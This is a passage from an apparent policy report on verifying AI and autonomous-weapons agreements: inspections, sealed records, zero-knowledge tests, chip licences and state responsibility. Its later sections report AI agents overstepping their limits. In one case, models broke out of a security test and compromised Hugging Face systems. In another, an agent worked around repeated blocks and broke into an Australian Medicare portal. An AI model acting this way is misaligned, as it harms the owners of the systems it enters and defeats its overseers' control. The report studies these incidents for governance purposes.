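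One of Mittelsteadt's two proposals for detecting or discouraging changes after an inspection is to hash the approved code and obfuscate it. Obfuscation makes the code hard to understand and therefore hard to alter. Inspectors could later check whether the code still matches the hashes, although a state with enough notice could restore the original code first.

The other is continuous monitoring of Van Eck radiation, the faint signals that electronic equipment gives off. A monitor attached to the weapon would learn the normal pattern and report any deviation. This could reveal an update between inspections, but spies use the same radiation to work out what a computer is doing, so the inspected state would risk revealing its weapon's workings to a rival. False alarms would also be common in a large fleet. If each monitor raised one every 1,000 days, 10,000 drones would produce ten a day. The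 CSET report acknowledges that researchers still have to establish whether its mechanisms would work technically and in practice.

### Sealed records of each engagement

Inspectors could also examine records of what a weapon did instead of the weapon itself. The physicists Gubrud and Altmann (2013) proposed sealed records for this purpose in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, written for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics who favour a ban. They started from the concern that a state that violates an agreement may gain an advantage in war over one that keeps it.

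In such a system, a state would record each engagement, including what the operator saw, which command the operator gave and when. It would keep the record and give an international body only a hash of it. If another state later alleged that a weapon had attacked without human approval, the accused state would show the body its record of that strike, and the body would check it against the hash. Until then, nobody abroad would see the record, which makes this proposal much less intrusive than inspecting the software. Software updates would also matter less, because the record concerns a particular strike rather than the weapon's condition on the day of an inspection.

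But the hash cannot prove that the original record was true. If states submitted hashes once a day, a violator would have up to a day to invent an approval, and a program could produce false approvals automatically. Investigators would need other evidence to expose a false approval. For example, if the target's forces had been jamming every frequency the drone could receive, a recorded approval five seconds before impact would be hard to believe. A strike with no record would be easier to judge, since the parties could agree to treat a missing record as a violation in itself.

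In *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, Gubrud and Altmann argue that the prospect of such proof after the event should deter states from using autonomous weapons. They also propose routine inspections of sites where states develop, test and store similar weapons, and would rely on national intelligence to detect any banned programme large enough to be a strategic threat. They think the risk of exposure would then outweigh military benefits that are "uncertain and hypothetical".

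That last assumption is less plausible now than when it was made. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) refers to growing reports that armies are already using autonomous weapons on the battlefield. Jamming also gives a state a strong reason to let a drone finish its attack without a human operator. A state that is fighting for survival may not care much about being exposed after the war. The proposal is more promising for isolated strikes and border clashes, after which both governments want to avoid a wider conflict and have a reason to open their records.

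### The UN talks of 2026

None of these proposals has made much progress in the UN talks. The December 2025 draft contains no international verification. It relies on each state to review the legality of its own weapons and investigate its own incidents, and only encourages states to exchange review practices. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), which comments on a July 2026 draft, the International Committee of the Red Cross wanted to add a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, and to restrict the others to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. It did not list verification among the missing elements.

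The July draft could have helped with verification because it required weapons to be predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable. Traceability would have obliged states to keep some record of how a weapon came to attack a target, and an investigator could later have asked to see it. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists a revised draft from 3 September, the day before the group's last meeting. The text the group then adopted mentioned none of the four qualities. Human Rights Watch names Russia and the United States among the states that insisted on weakening the text. Neither Human Rights Watch's account nor the chair's summary of the adopted text mentions verification. Türkiye stated for the record that nothing in the report should require states to share source code or training data, which inspectors would need for several of the methods above.

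In November the treaty's 128 parties met in Geneva to decide what to do with the text. According to Jurist, a legal news service, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating a binding instrument. But the CCW makes decisions by consensus, so any party can block one. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposal was weakened. It began as a mandate to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By two o'clock on the final morning it had become a mandate to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, the proposal used "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer included the phrase "prohibitions and restrictions".

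The conference's president, Julien Thöni, confirmed that some countries had objected to the word "negotiate" but did not name them, according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). The public evidence that Russia refused the word therefore comes from reporting on closed meetings. Jurist reports that the United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons.

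Under the adopted mandate, the expert group will develop an instrument in 2027 and 2028. The parties have not decided whether it will be binding. The group could still add verification, but any state can veto that.

### Whether rules without verification are worth having

Supporters of such rules can point out that much of the law of war works without inspectors. Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires its parties to determine whether a new weapon would break international law. A lawyer inside a defence ministry can see the software, question the engineers and stop a weapon before anyone fires it. A foreign inspector is unlikely to be able to do the same. These reviews also bring some openness. Boulanin notes in *Implementing Article 36 Weapon Reviews in the Light of Increasing Autonomy* that they take so much money and expertise that states have a strong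 incentive to share information.

Rules can also create a stigma. CIVICUS Lens' *Killer robots* recounts how states that wanted more than the CCW's restrictions on landmines agreed on a complete ban outside it. Parties to that treaty have destroyed more than 50 million stored mines, although the United States, Russia and China never joined. Løvold thinks that states serious about autonomous weapons will now also have to act outside the CCW. Such a treaty could influence what manufacturers offer and what allies tolerate, and would give journalists and courts a standard to apply.

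Opponents can answer that stigma has the least effect when it is most needed. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they would leave the landmine treaty because they feared a Russian attack. Voluntary norms on military AI have also lost support. More than 60 countries signed the 2024 Seoul summit text, but only 35 of 85 participants signed its successor, according to CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*. Harack and colleagues compare the underlying difficulty to a prisoner's dilemma, in which both states would benefit from restraint but neither dares to go first. A state that kept an unverified ban on autonomous drones might lose a battle to one that did not.

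This objection is strong against a ban on weapons that would help to win a war, but much weaker against rules that a state has its own reasons to keep. No commander wants a weapon that attacks friendly troops, cannot be switched off or behaves unpredictably, so requirements for testing and off switches can work even if rivals ignore them. The same applies to a duty to keep records of each engagement, since an army needs them to investigate its own mistakes. The records would also give foreign investigators evidence if states later agreed to let them in, so the loss of traceability from the September text is serious.

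## What inspection reveals besides compliance

Most evidence of compliance also reveals other information. For example, a record that lets foreign investigators confirm that an officer approved a strike might also show them how the weapon finds its targets. Political scientists call this problem the transparency-security trade-off. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that it is the main reason states so seldom agree to limit their weapons.

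### When no level of access will do

Coe and Vaynman ask why states don't make deals to avoid arms races, which often leave both sides poorer and in much the same relative position. Fear of secret cheating, the usual explanation, is not enough, because a state could remove the other's fear by letting in enough inspectors. It refuses because inspectors also learn things that would help the inspectors' government in a war or an arms race, and that government cannot credibly promise not to use them.

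An agreement therefore needs enough access to deter cheating, but not so much that the verifying state would do better to exploit what it learned than to keep the agreement. If p is the chance of detecting a violation, and more access raises p, the model comes down to:

p_min ≤ p ≤ p_max

Here p_min is the lowest chance of detection that deters cheating, and p_max is the highest the inspected state can safely allow. If p_min is larger than p_max, no agreement is possible.

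Take the state from the earlier example, which gains 4 from undetected cheating and loses 6 when caught, so that p_min is 40 percent. Suppose the agreement is worth 5 to the verifying state, and attacking or outbuilding its rival without inside knowledge would be worth 2. Its satellites and spies give it a 10 percent chance of detection. If every further 10 percentage points of detection also reveal secrets worth 1.5, turning on the rival becomes as attractive as the agreement at 30 percent. The inspected state cannot safely go above that, so there is no deal. If inspectors learned only a third as much along the way, p_max would be 70 percent, and any level of access between 40 and 70 would work. (In the full model the two states can also shift benefits between them, so what counts is whether the deal produces enough in total to keep both in it.)

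If satellites and spies alone can reach p_min, the states need no inspections. Coe and Vaynman use this to explain why the great powers of the 1920s limited battleships, which spies could count in the shipyards, but not aircraft or armies. They also find that without the trade-off, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat, because the parties could keep adding access until cheating was no longer worthwhile. For AI, reducing what a check reveals besides compliance may therefore help an agreement as much as making the check more accurate.

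### Saddam's palaces and the factory at Votkinsk

After the 1991 Gulf War, UN inspectors had to verify that Iraq had given up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspections. Almost all the obstruction concerned sites tied to Saddam Hussein's personal safety. His palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them. The office that had concealed the weapons programmes also ran his bodyguard. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had penetrated the inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

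Captured recordings of Saddam's meetings are good evidence about his motives. They are weaker evidence that better-designed inspections would have prevented the war, since a government that wanted him gone might have rejected any deal that left him in power. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues similarly that in arms control generally, the espionage problem matters only if both sides are open to a deal.

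The trade-off between verifying compliance and protecting secrets became milder under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. Once the United States stopped seeking inspections anywhere at any time, the negotiators agreed to much more limited ones. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) reports that thirty American inspectors lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years and checked every truck that left, without needing to see the production line. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes how inspectors under the treaty could also tell missile types apart by the neutrons the missiles gave off.

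### What an inspector of AI systems could learn

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, study how a technology's mix of civilian and military uses affects cooperation. A missile silo is easy to recognize and stands apart from civilian industry, while a fermenter may hold beer, vaccine or a biological weapon, and the factory around it contains many trade secrets. Daley places large AI clusters between the two, because they are visible but may do commercial, scientific and secret work on the same chips. Daley is writing about training, however, and restrictions on use seem closer to the fermenter, since inspectors have to know what the chips are working on.

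| Evidence | What it helps to establish | What else a rival could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Number and location of chips | Nothing is running undeclared | How much computing the state could mobilise in a crisis, and where to attack it |
| Power use and outages | Declared work accounts for the chips' time | How reliable the data centres are, and when a laboratory runs its experiments |
| Model weights | The approved model is running | The model itself, and how to fool it |
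| Code and training data | The model has the agreed properties | Methods that took the developer years to find |
| Requests and answers | Nobody used the model for a forbidden task | Users' identities, intelligence targets and military plans |
| Approval records | A human made the decision | Who gives the orders, and how quickly |

A model's weights are more damaging to lose than some other secrets, because a spy who copies them has the finished product, while one who photographs a missile still needs a factory to build it. A request to a model may contain both the evidence an inspector needs and the secret a state wants to protect in the same sentence. For example, if an officer asks a model which bridges could carry a column of tanks into a neighbouring country, an inspector can't read enough to judge the task without also learning the plan.

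Inspection can reveal weakness. In the early 1930s the British Admiralty opposed inspections partly because its stocks of war material had run dangerously low, and their value depended on other countries not knowing how low they were. A government with fewer working AI chips than its rivals assume would have the same reason to refuse a count.

### Daley's three warnings

Daley draws three warnings from this history. The example is an agreement that would require the United States and China to declare large training runs, but most of the reasoning also applies to deployed systems.

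Coe and Vaynman's trade-off applies to AI because the same buildings and records that provide evidence of compliance also reveal secrets. Engineers therefore have to find a way to separate the two.

Daley also warns that better monitoring can make spying more effective. Software that detects a forbidden computation can extract other information from the same data. A series of harmless-looking reports on chip use, combined with satellite images, job advertisements and shipping records, might reveal when a laboratory will finish its next model. The inspected state also has to consider what future software could extract from data its rival has stored.

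The third warning is that how much verification is adequate is a political rather than a technical decision, as it was with the number of inspections in 1963. Opponents of a nuclear test ban pointed out that a country could in principle muffle an explosion by setting it off in a huge underground cavity. How practical this was depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction, and the opponents chose the ones most favourable to a cheat and concluded that nobody could verify the ban.

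Daley's main claim is that progress on one of these problems can make another worse. Suppose the verifying state acquires a much better program for analysing power readings. The inspected state, afraid of what else the program might find, agrees to supply only monthly averages. The averages leave more doubt about compliance, so legislators in the verifying state demand access to the logs. This demand alarms the inspected state even more and makes agreement less likely.

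Vaynman's *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) reaches a similar conclusion about AI as a monitoring tool. Vaynman expects AI analysis to hurt arms control because governments keep their algorithms secret, so a rival can't tell what the algorithms will infer. Small satellites operate from outside a country and don't need its consent, so Vaynman expects them to help.

Neither Daley nor Vaynman measures how strong these effects are. The spiral can be avoided, as it was when the missile treaty's negotiators reduced access, accepted the extra doubt and reached an agreement. Daley hopes to slow the spiral by having both countries test monitoring equipment together before they negotiate, to find out what it detects and what it leaks. Scientists took two decades to do this for the nuclear test ban, which is far too long for AI. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, is more optimistic and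 thinks new tools could make AI rules credible without exposing the secrets of states or companies.

### Managed access and delay

Under managed access, the inspected state lets inspectors in but negotiates what they may see. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for instance, allows a state to cover sensitive equipment and log off its computers during a challenge inspection. That protects secrets in a chemical plant, but in a data centre the inspectors need to check the computers themselves. It is also hard to limit what inspectors learn. Vaynman points out that a human inspector can look around and remember what they see, while a fixed camera records only what the parties have agreed.

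Scher and Thiergart suggest building AI data centres away from military sites and other data centres, so that inspectors come across fewer unrelated secrets. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran similarly involved thorough monitoring of civilian nuclear plants and very little monitoring of military bases. Separation would help with inspecting commercial services, but not with verifying a restriction on military use, because there the secrets are part of the system that inspectors need to check.

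Delaying inspectors' access to the logs lets some secrets go out of date first, but it does not protect an informant's name or a method the state still uses. The delay also gives a violator months or years before anyone can object, so it suits rules meant to deter violations better than rules meant to stop them.

### A data centre that neither side controls

In the jointly guarded data centre mentioned earlier, both sides would put their secrets on the same computers, and only the result would leave. Harack and colleagues would put the building in a country not closely aligned with either side. Nothing would enter or leave unless both sides agreed, and each might keep the right to wipe or destroy the computers' memory if someone attacked the site. With centres in several countries, no host could threaten to close the only one.

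States could begin building such a centre now, but Harack and colleagues say it faces security problems with no publicly known robust solution. Cutting it off from outside networks would keep out hackers, but the parties would still need to monitor the building remotely, and the equipment for this could leak secrets. Harack and colleagues consider the centre's feasibility a major crux for AI verification.

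Both sides also have to trust the computers inside. To be sure that an advanced chip has no hidden functions, a state would have to examine its design and watch its manufacture, which would expose some of the most valuable trade secrets in the industry. Older chips are easier to check but slower. Baker and colleagues list scanning a finished chip to confirm that its layout matches the published design as an open problem. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* proposes avoiding the problem with a network traffic gateway that needs no processor trusted by both sides, but the gateway is only a schematic design so far.

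### How a test can hide a warhead

Nuclear physicists have shown that an inspection can give a yes-or-no answer and reveal almost nothing else. They needed to confirm that a sealed container held a real warhead without revealing its design, so that the owner could get credit for dismantling it. Earlier systems measured the warhead electronically and displayed only a pass or fail, but each side feared that the other had tampered with the electronics.

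In *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016), Philippe, Goldston and colleagues avoided measuring the secret design. They sent neutrons through an object into detectors in which they leave visible bubbles. Dense parts block more neutrons, so the bubbles would normally form a picture of the design. The owner prevents this by putting bubbles into the detectors in advance. With a target of 1,200 bubbles, a spot where a genuine warhead lets through enough neutrons for 300 starts with 900, and a spot where it lets through enough for 700 starts with 500. If the object is genuine, every detector ends up with about 1,200, as if nothing had been in the way. The inspector could have predicted that result, so it reveals only that the object matches.

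The owner might prepare bubbles that would hide a fake warhead, so the inspector randomly chooses which prepared detectors to use on the suspect objects and which to use on a reference warhead known to be genuine. Bubbles prepared to hide a fake will produce a mismatch on the genuine warhead. With ten objects, including the reference, and a test that misses a mismatch 10 percent of the time, the best cheating strategy succeeds 19 percent of the time. Repeating the test lowers that figure.

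Philippe and colleagues tried this on cubes of steel and aluminium, not on warheads. The test clearly detected an added or missing steel cube. When they replaced one steel cube with aluminium, the signal was weaker, and chance alone would produce one like it about 1.3 percent of the time. The method also needs a genuine reference, perhaps a warhead that inspectors pick from a deployed missile, and it guarantees secrecy only if the owner prepares the detectors honestly. *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* describes a related experiment that let inspectors work out an upper limit on the warhead's mass, though the experiment's designers could make that limit too high to be useful.

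### Yes-or-no answers about AI

Comparison with a reference works well for checking which model is running, because inspectors can compare its hash with that of the approved weights without learning anything about the weights themselves. It doesn't work for checking how the model is used, because there is no reference conversation that every permitted conversation should match. A person or program has to judge the content instead, and this has to happen on a computer, which brings back the fear of tampering that the bubble detectors avoided.

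Harack and colleagues consider letting a human judge the difficult cases inside the neutral data centre. The assessor would send out a single bit, compliant or not, perhaps by raising a flag that both sides could see from outside. Because the assessor's memory can't be erased, they might have to accept a ban on working for governments or AI companies, or in extreme cases live in isolation for years. Harack and colleagues think such isolation is unworkable in most situations.

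A verifying state could learn a secret by combining the answers to many yes-or-no questions. If it may ask whether the other state has more than 65,000 chips, then whether it has more than 32,000, and so on, 17 answers are enough to identify one number from 131,072 possibilities. To prevent this, the parties would have to fix the questions in advance and limit how often anyone could repeat them. Daley wants engineers to test every channel for this kind of leak and to give the inspected state a record of what each channel collected, kept and passed on. He calls this "filterability" and concedes that whether it can be achieved against a hostile state is still conjecture.

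A zero-knowledge proof still reveals the claim it proves, which may itself be sensitive, for example that a state has no AI system for defending its power grid. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) also cites proven limits on how quickly anyone can check a computation that relies on answers from an outside source, even when privacy is no concern.

### Spying devices and off-switches

An inspected state may accept all this in theory and still refuse to let a rival's device into its data centre. The inspected state needs to know what the device records, but the verifying state may be reluctant to explain how its best sensors work. Vaynman suggests that well-known, even outdated, technology can be easier for both sides to accept.

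Limiting how much data a device can send also helps protect secrets, especially large ones. A trillion-weight model at one byte per weight contains 8 trillion bits. A thief copying it through a daily report of 1,000 bits would need about 22 million years. The coordinates of a secret base, however, would fit in fewer than 100 bits, so a single report could reveal them.

The fear of a remote off-switch, which China has already expressed about Nvidia's chips, is reasonable because some proposals would make chips stop working unless they regularly received a licence. Harack and colleagues compare three ways of issuing the licences. If the inspected state issues them under observation, it can leave the agreement with all its chips working. If the verifying state issues them, the inspected state could lose the use of its chips by leaving, but the verifying state could also shut them down during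 an unrelated crisis. The parties could instead divide the power among several key holders. If all of them had to agree, any one holder, or an attack on one site, could block the licences. If three out of five were enough, the inspected state would have to trust that three would not combine against it.

Baker and colleagues recommend caution with any device that both checks and enforces compliance, and suggest requiring several parties to approve each enforcement action. An early agreement could leave out the off switch. A passive network tap, for example, only copies data and cannot turn off a chip. The gateway in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* also uses active taps, and the inspected state would want to know whether these could interrupt its traffic.

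### Turning verification on citizens

Most of these safeguards protect governments from each other and do much less for the people whose conversations pass through the system. A program that searches every request for signs of weapons work could search for criticism of the government if someone changed its list of topics. The rival state might notice the change but have no reason to object, and two governments that wanted to find dissidents could agree on the new list.

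Collecting transcripts is risky even when nobody intends harm. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* reports that hundreds of thousands of shared conversations with the chatbot Grok became publicly searchable, and that data brokers sold chatbot transcripts containing patients' medical details. An archive kept for treaty inspectors would be a much more attractive target. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) acknowledges that others could misuse verification mechanisms, and that research on them could also guide evaders.

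Baker and colleagues warn that unrestrained verification could concentrate information and power. Whoever controls the licences for advanced chips, for example, could decide which companies and countries may run advanced AI. One of their protections is the size threshold mentioned earlier, which exempts smaller users. But a government that wanted to catch every forbidden use, including those that need only one server, would have to watch nearly every user. Accepting that some small violations will go unnoticed is therefore partly a way to protect privacy. Where the parties need to search transcripts, they could keep the text on the operator's machines and publish the categories the program looks for. They could also let courts or an independent body in each country confirm that it looks for nothing else, though this would be worth little in a country without independent courts.

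## Deciding that a violation has occurred

However little an inspection reveals, somebody has to decide what its results mean. A failed recomputation or an odd power reading is only evidence. Before a government can credibly accuse another of breaking an agreement, it needs answers to four questions:

- Did the event happen?
- Did it break the rule?
- Who did it?
- Is a state answerable for it?

If a hospital's computers fail, the cause could be a violation of the rule against AI-run cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, but engineers may need weeks to establish that an intruder caused the failure and that an AI model, not a person, chose the commands. If the hospital is not on the list of protected facilities, nobody has broken the rule, however bad the damage. Tracing the commands to a foreign server does not identify the person who rented it. If that person is a criminal with no link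 to any government, the victim may have no state to accuse.

An official who is "highly confident" in an accusation may be sure of one part of it and guessing at another. Whether an activity violated the agreement is partly a legal question, so better sensors cannot settle it.

### When a state is answerable

The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the main rules in its 2001 articles on state responsibility. The articles are not a treaty, but courts treat much of their content as customary law, which binds all states. The articles apply to breaches of legal obligations. The Lima and Shenzhen understandings create no legal obligations, but governments could borrow the rules to decide whose conduct counts as a state's under a political commitment.

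A state is responsible for the actions of its organs, such as its army, ministries and intelligence agencies, even when officials exceed their authority or disobey orders. It is also responsible for the actions of companies that its law empowers to exercise government authority, such as a contractor that guards prisoners.

A state is responsible for other private acts if it instructed the people involved, or directed or controlled what they did. Courts have disagreed about how much control this takes. In 1986 the International Court of Justice found that the United States had financed, trained and armed the contras, a rebel force in Nicaragua. It did not hold the United States responsible for the contras' own crimes, because nobody had proved that it had "effective control" of the operations in which they committed them. An international criminal tribunal later preferred a looser test of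 "overall control" for organised armed groups, but in 2007 the International Court of Justice kept its stricter test. A state that sponsors hackers is therefore not necessarily responsible for everything they do.

A state can also be responsible for failing to prevent harm that it knew about. In 1946, mines in Albanian waters damaged two British destroyers and killed more than forty sailors. The International Court of Justice never established who had laid the mines, but it held Albania responsible because nobody could have laid them without Albania's knowledge and Albania had not warned the ships.

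It is less clear whether the same duty applies to computers. In 2015 a UN group of government experts, including Americans, Russians and Chinese, agreed that states should not knowingly let others use their territory for wrongful acts online. They called this a voluntary norm, and some governments doubt that existing law requires it. An AI agreement could remove the doubt by requiring each state to stop reported misuse within, say, three days.

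### Misused services, borrowed models and disobedient agents

If a foreign customer uses an American company's model to attack a power grid in a third country, the United States is not responsible merely because the company is American, since it neither ordered nor controlled the attack. It might be responsible under a duty to prevent harm if its officials knew about the attack and let it continue. The customer's own government is responsible if the customer works for it or acted under its control. That connection would have been the hardest part to prove in the campaign that Anthropic reported in 2025.

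An attack that uses another country's open-weight model gives even less evidence of who was responsible. Investigators might recognise a Chinese model from the code it writes, but anyone could have downloaded it. An attacker might choose it to cast suspicion on China. Publishing a model does not make a state or company responsible for every later use of it. China would be responsible only if it played some other part in the attack, or if the agreement restricted the release of such models.

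AI agents, which carry out a series of actions on their own, can also exceed their instructions. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes models that broke out of an internal security test and compromised part of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had told the models to target Hugging Face. OpenAI is a private company, so the law of state responsibility would not attribute the models' actions to the United States unless the government had instructed or controlled the company's conduct.

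If an army's agent had done the same, the state would struggle to avoid responsibility by saying that the agent had disobeyed, because a state is responsible even for soldiers who disobey orders. It would be harder to decide whether an accident breaks the rule. State responsibility does not generally require intent, but a particular rule may. If the parties excuse accidents, every violator will claim one, but otherwise a single faulty agent could put a well-meaning state in breach. They could compromise by treating an unintended intrusion as a violation only if the state fails to report it by a deadline.

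### The Medicare portal incident

An incident in Australia in 2026 shows how slow reporting can be without such a deadline. On 18 June, American time, OpenAI researchers used an internal model to look up public spending on medicine, according to the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026). The agent ran into repeated blocks and found ways around them. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in parliament, adds that the agent lacked the usual safeguards on public models. It tried and failed to get non-public data from a health research institute, then broke into a portal run by the government agency Services Australia for statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance scheme.

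The agent found a way to run commands on the portal's server without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and wrote a small test file to the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records or kept its access.

| Date in 2026, Australian time | Event | Who then knew |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June, about 4 to 5 am | The agent breaks into the portal | Apparently nobody |
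| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the incident after a review of past agent runs | OpenAI |
| 10 September, 2.42 am | OpenAI emails an address meant for cybersecurity tips from the public | Nobody in government reads it that day |
| 11 September, 2.12 pm | Staff find the email in a daily check | Services Australia's cybersecurity team |
| 14 September | The team starts to test the claim, and its head warns other technology executives | Executives at the agency |
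| 15 September | The team confirms the vulnerability, and the agency reports it to the national cyber security centre | The centre |
| About 18 September | The agency tells the responsible minister, Katy Gallagher | The minister |
| 19 September | The news reaches the prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and the AI Safety Institute | The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, by the end of that weekend |
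| 24 September | Albanese announces the breach from New York | The public |

The Australian prime minister's office learned of the breach 92 days after it happened. OpenAI took up to 54 days to notice and document the breach, then another 29 to tell anyone in Australia. The Australian government took the remaining nine days to inform the prime minister's office. OpenAI's email described the problem as a "security vulnerability", which may have made the email look like a routine tip.

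Albanese told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that both the delay and the use of a public mailbox were unacceptable. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor" because the portal held aggregated statistics (quoted in Xinhua, *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable*, 2026). On 28 September, OpenAI apologised for unauthorised access to Australian government websites (OpenAI, *How we will do better for Australia*, 2026). Four days later it disclosed a breach of another agency (ABC News, *OpenAI reveals another hack into a government agency in Australia*, 2026). Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, answered to Australian lawmakers on 6 October (The Straits Times, *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust*, 2026).

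No agreed restriction covered the incident, so it was not a violation in the sense used here. OpenAI's admission and the agency's tests showed that the intrusion had happened and who was behind it. It was less clear whether the intrusion broke Australian law, and Prime Minister Albanese sought advice on whether anyone had committed an offence. When a journalist asked if a state might be behind it, he talked about establishing the facts. In public, Australia complained to OpenAI and did not accuse the United States.

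Because OpenAI named itself, the case doesn't show whether investigators could trace an attack to a government that denied it. But it does weaken the assumption that a victim can rely on its own records to detect violations of restrictions on cyberattacks. Nothing in the published timeline suggests that Services Australia had noticed the intrusion in the 83 days before OpenAI's email.

OpenAI could find the incident only because it still had records of its agents' work. Its review covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". To reduce the risk of leaks, Baker and colleagues suggest keeping sensitive verification data for perhaps only a few days, especially if no discrepancy turns up. Under such a rule, the evidence from 19 June might have been deleted by the end of the month. Keeping only the hashes for longer would not help, since nobody can rebuild a record from its hash.

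The official inquiry by the prime minister's department, *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, found OpenAI's first disclosure inadequate in both timing and method. It also criticised the government's own procedures, which officials had designed for malicious attacks and which did not identify this incident as something new. In November the government accepted all 18 recommendations. One is to consider mandatory reporting of AI safety incidents by a deadline, but EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that this creates no duty yet. Another is to set out options for a "failure to prevent" offence, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) notes that, for now, companies decide how,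 when and what to report.

### Clarification and challenge inspections

Arms control treaties usually require states to ask questions before they make accusations. Under the 1972 agreement on offensive missiles, the United States and the Soviet Union raised their doubts in the Standing Consultative Commission, which met in private. In 1973 American analysts saw the Soviets digging new silos of an unfamiliar design, which would have broken the agreement if they were for missiles. The Soviets replied that the silos were for launch control, and the United States gathered more intelligence and concluded that they were. The commission could not rule on disputes, but its talks kept this misunderstanding from becoming a public accusation.

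Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state that receives a request for clarification has ten days to provide enough information to resolve the doubt. If the answer is unsatisfactory, the requesting state can request a challenge inspection of any site in the country, and the suspected state may not refuse. The convention's executive council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote against it within 12 hours. The nuclear test ban treaty, which has not entered into force, instead requires 30 of the 51 members of its council to approve an inspection.

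No state is known to have requested a challenge inspection since the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997. A government that did so would have to reveal some of its suspicions, and would be embarrassed if inspectors found nothing. The procedure is also slow, because the suspected state can take up to 108 hours after inspectors arrive in the country to let them into the site. Cleaning a chemical plant in that time is hard, but an operator can delete a model in seconds. For AI, challenge inspections would work best if operators had already committed to their logs, because inspectors could then see that a record was missing even if they could not recover it.

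Some states will refuse to cooperate with inspections. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement could define refusal as a procedural violation, and that the verifying state could also presume a substantive one, as in nuclear non-proliferation. In 1993 North Korea refused to let the IAEA inspect two sites that seemed to hold undeclared nuclear waste. The agency's board found North Korea in non-compliance without having to prove that it was making a bomb, and reported that the agency could not verify that no material had gone missing.

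Treating refusal of an inspection as a violation stops a state from benefiting by hiding evidence, but refusal is an unreliable sign of what the state is hiding. Saddam Hussein, for example, obstructed inspectors largely to protect himself. An agreement could treat refusal as a violation only after the state had also turned down less intrusive alternatives, such as a check in a neutral data centre.

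Treaties also differ in who makes the finding. In the IAEA, inspectors report the facts and a board of governments judges compliance. The body that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention could at first establish whether chemical weapons had been used in Syria, but not who had used them. In 2018, its members voted 82 to 24 to let it identify those responsible. Two years later, its investigators concluded that the Syrian air force had carried out three attacks in 2017. Syria and Russia rejected the finding.

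In an agreement between two states, each normally decides for itself whether the other has complied. A joint technical body could settle narrow questions, such as whether an approved model could have produced a logged answer, and leave governments to argue about responsibility. Neither state would have to accept the body's findings, but each would find it harder to reject a test result that its own engineers had helped produce.

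### Russia's 9M729 missile

The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned ground-launched missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometres. In 2013 the United States told Russia that it suspected a violation, and in July 2014 it accused Russia publicly. It did not name the missile, the 9M729, until late 2017.

American officials later described how they thought Russia had hidden the violation. The treaty allowed a state to test a missile meant for ships or aircraft from a fixed launcher on land. The officials said Russia had flown the 9M729 well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, and then less than 500 kilometres from a mobile one. Each test could look lawful by itself, but together they let Russia develop a mobile ground-launched missile with a forbidden range.

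For years Russia replied that it did not know which missile the Americans meant. After the Americans named it, Russia admitted that the missile existed but denied that it could fly 500 kilometres. In January 2019 Russian officers showed its launcher and canister to journalists and foreign military attachés, and said the missile's maximum range was 480 kilometres. The United States did not attend, arguing that a display could not show how far the missile flew. Russia also accused the United States of violations, including missile-defence launchers in Romania that it said could fire cruise missiles.

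By then, the only dispute was over how far the missile could fly. Nobody disputed that it existed or that the Russian state was answerable for it. The treaty's inspections had ended in 2001, and its consultative commission discussed the missile in 2016 and 2017 but could not order a test. The treaty ended in August 2019 with the dispute unresolved. Six years later, in October 2025, Ukraine's foreign minister told Reuters that Russia had been firing the missile, the 9M729, at Ukraine. A military source said that one had flown more than 1,200 kilometres. If so, the Americans were right about the range.

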